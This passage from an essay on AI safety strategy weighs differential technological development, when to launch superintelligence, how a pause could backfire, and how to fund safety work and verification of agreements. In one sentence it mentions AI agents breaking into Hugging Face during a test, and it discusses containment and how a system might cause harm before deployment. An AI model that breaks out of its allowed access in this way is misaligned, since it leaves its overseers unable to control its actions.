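Bostrom thought nobody could reliably ban a technology with large commercial potential. A ban would have to hold in many independent countries, and with something like self-replicating nanobots, a single breach could be fatal. But people can still affect how fast different technologies develop, and perhaps which come first. He therefore wanted to slow dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, "especially those that ameliorate the hazards posed by other technologies". In biology, that meant promoting vaccines, sensors and protective gear while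 delaying biological weapons.

His 2014 book *Superintelligence* distinguished state risks from step risks. A state risk, such as nuclear war, accumulates for as long as people are exposed to it. A step risk comes from making a transition, such as creating superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). Delaying the transition adds to the state risks, and it reduces the step risk only if somebody uses the time to make the transition safer.

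### Hard cases and coupled progress

Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, argues that it is often unclear which technologies are protective. A missile shield defends a country but might make it more willing to strike first. Some consider geoengineering a remedy for climate change, while Bostrom has listed some forms of it among the technologies to avoid.

Bostrom's 2002 paper classed superintelligence as a technology worth promoting because it could help reduce other dangers, including those from nanotechnology. Nielsen suspects few people would agree today, though he finds it plausible that defending against other technologies will require superintelligence. A donor who followed the paper's advice in 2002 could have funded capability work, believing it was protective. Nielsen therefore wants independent people with different views to keep reassessing such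 judgements.

He also thinks Bostrom dismissed bans too quickly. A ban can help without stopping everyone, just as a lock is useful even though it won't stop a determined burglar. Opponents of nuclear power never got it banned everywhere, but they may have made some kinds of reactor too expensive for anyone to develop.

A different objection is that safety and capability may advance together. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) set out this argument in *Against racing to AGI* as part of the case for racing, which they reject. More capable models give safety researchers better systems to study, and results from weak models may not apply to strong ones. Capable models can also do some of the research. If safety work depends heavily on frontier models, slowing their development will slow safety work too.

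Governments might avoid part of this problem by treating some AI capabilities as more dangerous than others. Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* proposes restricting very large training runs only if they aim to produce AI that could automate AI research, design chips or create catastrophic technologies such as engineered pathogens. Governments would also subsidise AI for forecasting, policy analysis and negotiating agreements. Forethought acknowledges that outsiders might be able to retrain a permitted model into a prohibited one. Someone would also have to set a limit on how much permitted models could help with AI research.

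### The break-even rule

A donor can compare a project's effects on when the safe method and dangerous AI arrive without perfectly classifying technologies. The safety margin is the number of months by which the safe method arrives before dangerous AI, and it is negative if the safe method arrives later. If a project brings the safe method forward by *a* months and dangerous AI forward by *b* months, the margin changes by *a* − *b*, so it improves only when *a* exceeds *b*.

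Suppose the safe method is due in 75 months and dangerous AI in 60, which makes the margin −15 months. Suppose also that a project speeds up safety research by 5% and capability research by 1%. The safe method then arrives in 75/1.05 = 71.4 months, so *a* is 3.6 months. Dangerous AI arrives in 60/1.01 = 59.4 months, so *b* is 0.6 months. The margin improves by three months, to −12. These inputs are illustrative, since nobody has measured any of them.

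Dangerous AI is still expected before the safe method, but the dates are uncertain. If the gap between them follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 25 months, the project raises the chance that the safe method comes first from 27% to 32%. The project would have to speed up capability research by 6.3% to cancel that gain. Christiano estimated that having a tenth of all AI researchers work on safety would speed it up by less than 1%.

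The value of three months depends on how close the race already is:

| Expected margin before the project | Chance of safety first, before | Chance of safety first, after a three-month gain |
|---|---|---|
| −60 months | 0.8% | 1.1% |
| −15 months | 27% | 32% |
| 0 months | 50% | 55% |
| +30 months | 88% | 91% |

A project that gains three months is worth little to someone who expects the safe method to arrive five years after dangerous AI, and that person may reasonably prefer a long halt. Someone who expects the two to arrive at nearly the same time will value the same project about fifteen times as highly.

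A small chance of a large mistake can cancel most of the benefit. Suppose the project has a 10% chance of starting a commercial race that brings dangerous AI 30 months closer. If that happens, the chance of safety coming first is only 4.9%. The overall chance of safety coming first is then 0.9 × 31.5% + 0.1 × 4.9%, or about 29%, which removes nearly two-thirds of the gain.

The rule also covers a pause, for which both numbers are negative or zero. If a pause delays dangerous AI by 12 months and safety research continues normally, the margin improves by 12 months. If the pause also delays the safe method by nine months, because researchers have no new models to study, the margin improves by only three. If it delays both by 12 months, the margin doesn't change. The objection about coupled progress is therefore a claim about how long a pause would delay the safe method. Researchers could investigate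 this by recording how many safety projects stall when a company holds back a model.

The rule assumes that developers will use a safe method once it exists, but they may not if it has serious drawbacks. EA Forum's *Alignment tax* defines the term as the additional cost of making an AI aligned, and credits Christiano with distinguishing two ways to deal with it. People can persuade developers to accept the tax, individually or by agreement with each other, or they can reduce it. A method that reduces the performance of a company's models by a tenth may be ready years before dangerous AI and still protect nobody, if the company that first builds dangerous AI decides not to use it.

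### What postponement is worth by itself

Postponement gives people more time, but it also delays whatever good a safe superintelligence would do. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks a superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing.

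Those deaths come to about 62 million a year, or 0.78% of 8 billion people. If a safe superintelligence would have prevented them all, delaying it by a year would save more of the people now living than it would lose only if the delay lowered the risk of extinction by more than 0.78 percentage points. The threshold would be lower in practice, because new treatments would take time to reach everyone.

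Bostrom measures years of life instead of deaths. He assumes people now have an average of 40 years left, and would have 1,400 if their death rate stayed at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If the only choice were to launch superintelligence now or never, launching would raise average life expectancy as long as the risk of extinction was below 1 − 40/1,400, or 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33%.

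Waiting changes the comparison because safety work can lower the risk. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before launch (1/40), *m*₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and *r* the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. Another year's wait is worthwhile as long as the fall in risk outweighs the deaths during that year. In Bostrom's model, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

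(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r).

(If the risk falls by a fraction *g* each year, *r* is −ln(1 − *g*).) His formula gives these waiting times:

| Fall in risk per year | Risk at which to launch | Wait if risk is now 5% | Wait if risk is now 20% | Wait if risk is now 50% | Wait if risk is now 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | None | 14 years |
| 10% | 19% | None | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
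| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The longest waits make sense when the initial risk is high and safety progress is moderate or slow. Waiting is nearly pointless when progress is very slow, and a long wait is unnecessary when it is very fast.

The formula probably exaggerates the cost of a short delay. A constant death rate of one in 40 is 2.5% a year, more than three times the current rate of 0.78%, because most people are young or middle-aged and most of their deaths are decades away. With 0.78% in the formula, the wait for an initial risk of 20% and yearly progress of 10% grows from eight months to 11 years. (The death rate of people now alive will rise as they age, which would shorten the wait somewhat.)

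The answer also differs from person to person. At 10% progress a year, someone with a life expectancy of five years would gain from launching at any risk up to 65%. A healthy young person can wait much longer. Bostrom adds that a medical breakthrough without superintelligence could justify decades of delay, though he doesn't estimate how likely one is.

In his 2026 paper, Bostrom counts only people who are already alive. In 2003 he considered everyone who might ever live, and found that even a very long delay could be best if it lowered the risk of extinction. If civilisation could last a billion years, a delay of 10 million years would lose it 1% of its future, about the same expected loss as one percentage point of extinction risk.

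On that view, the main danger in waiting is that something else destroys civilisation first. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighs the risk of launching against this background risk. If the background risk is 0.1% a year and safety work reduces an initial AI risk of 20% by 10% a year, humanity is most likely to survive both dangers by waiting 29 years, until the AI risk is just under 1%. The justified wait is therefore eight months, 11 years or 29 years, depending on whose deaths count and on the assumed death rate.

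Binder concludes that developers who care mainly about their own lives have more reason than humanity as a whole to gamble on an early launch, so spreading safety techniques may not always reduce the risk of extinction. This is another way the risk compensation in Trammell's model can arise.

### When a pause is most useful, and how it can backfire

Safety work may not progress at a constant rate. In a more detailed model, Bostrom expects very rapid gains for weeks or months after developers have a deployable AGI, because researchers can test the real system and use it to help with their work. He then expects fast progress for about another year, and slower progress once the easier problems run out. In many of his scenarios, it is best to get to AGI quickly and then pause for a few months or years before deploying it widely.

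Bostrom's advice to hurry towards AGI depends on developers keeping the system contained until it is deployed. His models assume that the catastrophe happens at launch, but OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. If a system can do serious harm while researchers are still studying it, the most productive period for safety research is also dangerous, and a pause before training the system may be worth more than he suggests. His advice also works against ordinary field-building, because hurrying leaves new researchers less time to train.

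Bostrom also considers tests that give evidence of a system's risk. In his model, a system with a 10% risk of catastrophe passes each test 90% of the time, and one with a 95% risk passes 5% of the time. Several tests can therefore identify a very risky system, but they can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk. Their value also depends on whether anyone will delay a launch when a system fails them.

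He lists fourteen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. One is that computer chips and algorithms keep improving while nobody trains large models. If the cost of computing halves every two years, the same budget buys four times as much after a four-year pause. If algorithms also become twice as efficient every two years, developers can restart with the equivalent of sixteen times as much computing power. A training run that cost $1 billion before the pause would then cost about $63 million, and many more organisations could afford it.

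If developers quickly recover two of the four years lost to a pause, dangerous AI still arrives two years later, but progress after the pause is less gradual. A pause that also restricted chip production would reduce the jump in progress, but would do more harm to everyone else who uses computers.

Another objection is that a pause can restrict careful developers the most. A company that openly says it is building AGI is an easier target for regulation than one that describes a similar system as a business tool. The problem is worse when the pause is voluntary, because careful companies are more likely to join. If a careful company with a 12-month lead stops alone for 18 months, dangerous AI arrives 12 months later, but a less careful company builds it.

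A leader can avoid this by pausing for less time than its lead. Bostrom considers this kind of pause relatively attractive because it needs no new enforcement system and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he estimates that current leads are only a few months. A government or an international agreement could extend the pause, but this could push work into secret or military projects or make a temporary ban permanent.

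These are possibilities, and Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely they are. He also mentions possible benefits of a failed campaign, such as more money for safety research as an acceptable alternative to pausing. A donor therefore shouldn't assume that a failed call for a pause would be either harmless or useless.

### Early recruits and late research

The best use of a researcher's time also depends on how far away the danger is. Toby Ord argued in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) that people see the future less clearly the further away it is. Someone who works on a distant problem may choose the wrong problem, use methods that better tools will soon replace, or do what others would have done anyway. Ord thought specific research done at the time could easily be worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later.

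Other work is worth more if people do it early, such as choosing a better direction, gaining lasting skills and recruiting people who will recruit others. Ord guessed that an hour of early recruiting could produce a hundred hours of later work. At 20% growth a year, one unit of effort becomes 95 units after 25 years, but only 2.5 after five. This growth also stops once recruiters have reached most of the people who are naturally interested.

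Ord's advice relied on surveys in which researchers expected roughly human-level AI around 2040 or 2050, so he assumed 25 to 35 years before most of the risk. If the danger is as close as Amodei feared in 2026, recruits have much less time to bring in others, and researchers can see much more clearly what they need to fix. Ord's reasoning would then favour direct technical work over recruiting.

Ord argues in *Broad Timelines* that nobody has enough evidence to pin down when AI will transform the world, so people should plan a portfolio of work that allows for this uncertainty. One researcher can specialise in one possible timeline if others prepare for different ones, but if everybody prepared for 2028 and AGI took until 2045, the field would waste the extra time.

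Ord makes an exception for research that has to proceed in stages. Builders can't put up the tenth storey of a skyscraper before the ninth, however many people they hire. He is unsure how early such research needs to start, but notes that examples from business suggest a head start of a couple of years at most. If Yudkowsky is right that Friendly AI needs a long series of insights, the head start could need to be much longer.

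*Safety tax functions* (Cotton-Barratt, 2024) describes how the amount of safety work a technology needs can vary with its capability. It measures both safety and capability by the work needed to achieve them, for example in researcher-months. Under a constant safety tax, developers always need the same ratio of safety work to capability work.

Suppose the tax is a constant 10%. After 1,000 researcher-months of capability work, developers need 100 of safety work, and after 10,000 they need 1,000. The safety workforce has to keep growing with the industry, so early recruiting and training are valuable. Now suppose instead that there is a single hard problem that takes 500 researcher-months to solve and doesn't matter until capability work reaches 1,000. The total tax is 50% at that point but only 5% at 10,000.

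For a single problem, timing matters more than the size of the permanent workforce. If people can divide the problem, 50 of them can solve it in ten months, and much of the work can wait until they understand the system. If each step depends on the last, work has to start years earlier, because a late surge of money won't help. Donors who disagree about whether to spend early or late may therefore have different problems in mind.

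### Five conditions

A donor can check a proposal against five conditions, although not every proposal needs to meet them all:

1. **Converts can do useful safety work.** People who join the field because of the money should produce results that other safety researchers use. A funder can check this by following similar applicants whom it did and did not fund.
2. **Spillover is low.** The safe method should come forward by more months than dangerous AI does. Researchers can train the same model with and without a safety method, and check whether capability teams adopt the method for their own purposes.
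3. **Developers would not fund the work anyway.** A donor can ask companies what they plan to do over the next year or two, and compare their safety budgets before and after a grant.
4. **The lead is long enough to use.** If a safeguard takes six months to install and the next developer is four months behind, the leader can't finish without losing its place.
5. **Rivals also slow down.** Outsiders should be able to confirm that competing companies have reduced their large training runs and have not moved the work elsewhere.

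According to Nielsen, markets respond well to dangers that harm customers immediately and visibly, but poorly to harms that are delayed, hard to measure or spread across people who never bought the product. This pattern helps predict what developers would fund. After three de Havilland Comets, the first commercial jet aircraft, crashed in a year, other manufacturers soon learned to build safer jets. A catastrophe caused by some later AI would be the kind of harm that markets respond to poorly.

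The fourth condition depends partly on what developers must give up for safety. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* separates worse performance, the expense of the work, and the time it adds between pretraining and deployment. Money can cover the expense, but a rich company with a short lead may still be unable to spare the time. A donor could help such a company more by making a safeguard quicker to install than by paying for it.

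### Four uses of a dollar

Awareness campaigns, commercially useful methods, long-term theory and verification of agreements run into different conditions:

| Use | Converts do useful work | Low spillover | Developers would not pay | Needs a long lead | Needs rivals to slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness campaigns | Uncertain | Uncertain | Mostly true | Only if developers pause | Only if developers pause |
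| Commercially useful safety methods | Likely | Doubtful | Often false | If slow to install | No |
| Long-term alignment theory | For a few specialists | Likely | Mostly true | If the theory is slow to apply | No |
| Verification of agreements | Not essential | Likely | Partly true | No | Yes |

Most researchers already say that safety matters, so an awareness campaign has to do more than get them to say it. Suppose there are 1,000 safety researchers and 10,000 capability researchers, and that progress is proportional to their numbers. A campaign that adds ten safety researchers would bring the safe method in the earlier example forward by about three weeks. It would also have to attract about 125 people to capability work to cancel that gain.

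Those numbers favour campaigns, but they leave out the effect of converts who found companies. One who starts an AI laboratory may attract thousands of engineers and billions of dollars. A campaign aimed at people who can already do safety work, or at officials who could enforce a slowdown, carries less of that risk than one that spreads general excitement about how powerful AGI will be. It also depends less on recruits having years to bring in others.

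Companies, by contrast, willingly adopt commercially useful safety methods, and engineers can start work on them without retraining. *The case for a negative alignment tax* discusses the most favourable case for adoption, in which making an AI aligned also makes it more capable, so nobody would need to persuade or force a developer to use the method.

The same feature makes crowding out and capability spillover more likely. Suppose a grant makes a method available one month sooner than the company would have, which brings the whole safe approach forward by a month. If the extra sales speed up capability research by 2%, dangerous AI comes forward by 1.2 months, and the margin worsens by 0.2 months. Such a grant is more promising when one company would otherwise keep the method secret and the donor can get it to the others.

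Long-term alignment theory is less likely to replace company spending or to help sell a product. Its main difficulty is that it may not be finished before dangerous AI arrives. Suppose a programme needs eight years and there is a 25% chance that dangerous AI takes longer than that. If unfinished theory is useless, the completed programme has to be four times as valuable as a project that is certain to finish in time to be equally worth funding. The multiple is lower if early results help or if AI can do the later stages.

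Ord gives another reason to fund some theory before anyone needs it. Early research can reveal which parts of a problem matter and make a subject respectable enough to attract academics. A donor who funds theory for that reason should judge it partly by whether other researchers take up the questions, though a brilliant result that nobody else can follow may still be worth having.

Verification means checking that companies or countries keep to limits they have accepted. Forethought suggests regular audits during large training runs, or supervisors from an international project who work inside the companies. It considers this feasible because only a handful of organisations can afford such runs. Bostrom suggests that inspectors could confirm that the largest American and Chinese AI data centres were idle during a short joint pause.

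This work could change a developer's reasons for racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum present the argument for racing as a game in which each side gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one side races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0, so each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Suppose inspectors catch a cheat with probability *q*, early enough for the other side to start racing too. Cheating yields 4 − 2*q* on average, which is less than the 3 from holding back if *q* is above 50%. Inspection therefore doesn't have to be perfect to deter cheating, though the 50% is not an estimate, because the payoffs only rank the outcomes.

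Verification accomplishes little if nobody signs an agreement. Suppose there is a 10% chance of an agreement to slow down for 24 months, and that better inspection raises its chance of holding from 30% to 60%. The expected postponement is 0.1 × 0.3 × 24 months, or about three weeks. If the safe method slips by three-quarters as much as dangerous AI, the expected gain in the margin is only about five days. A modest grant could still be worthwhile, because gaining a few days worldwide this way may cost less than gaining them through technical research.

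Developers might pay for some of this, since each wants to know what its rivals are doing. But a company has less reason to fund inspectors who could expose its own cheating, and rivals may distrust inspectors whom it pays. An independent donor can avoid that conflict of interest. The donor also has to fund the tools before negotiators need them, since doubts like Joliot's about whether every laboratory would comply can stop an agreement at the start.
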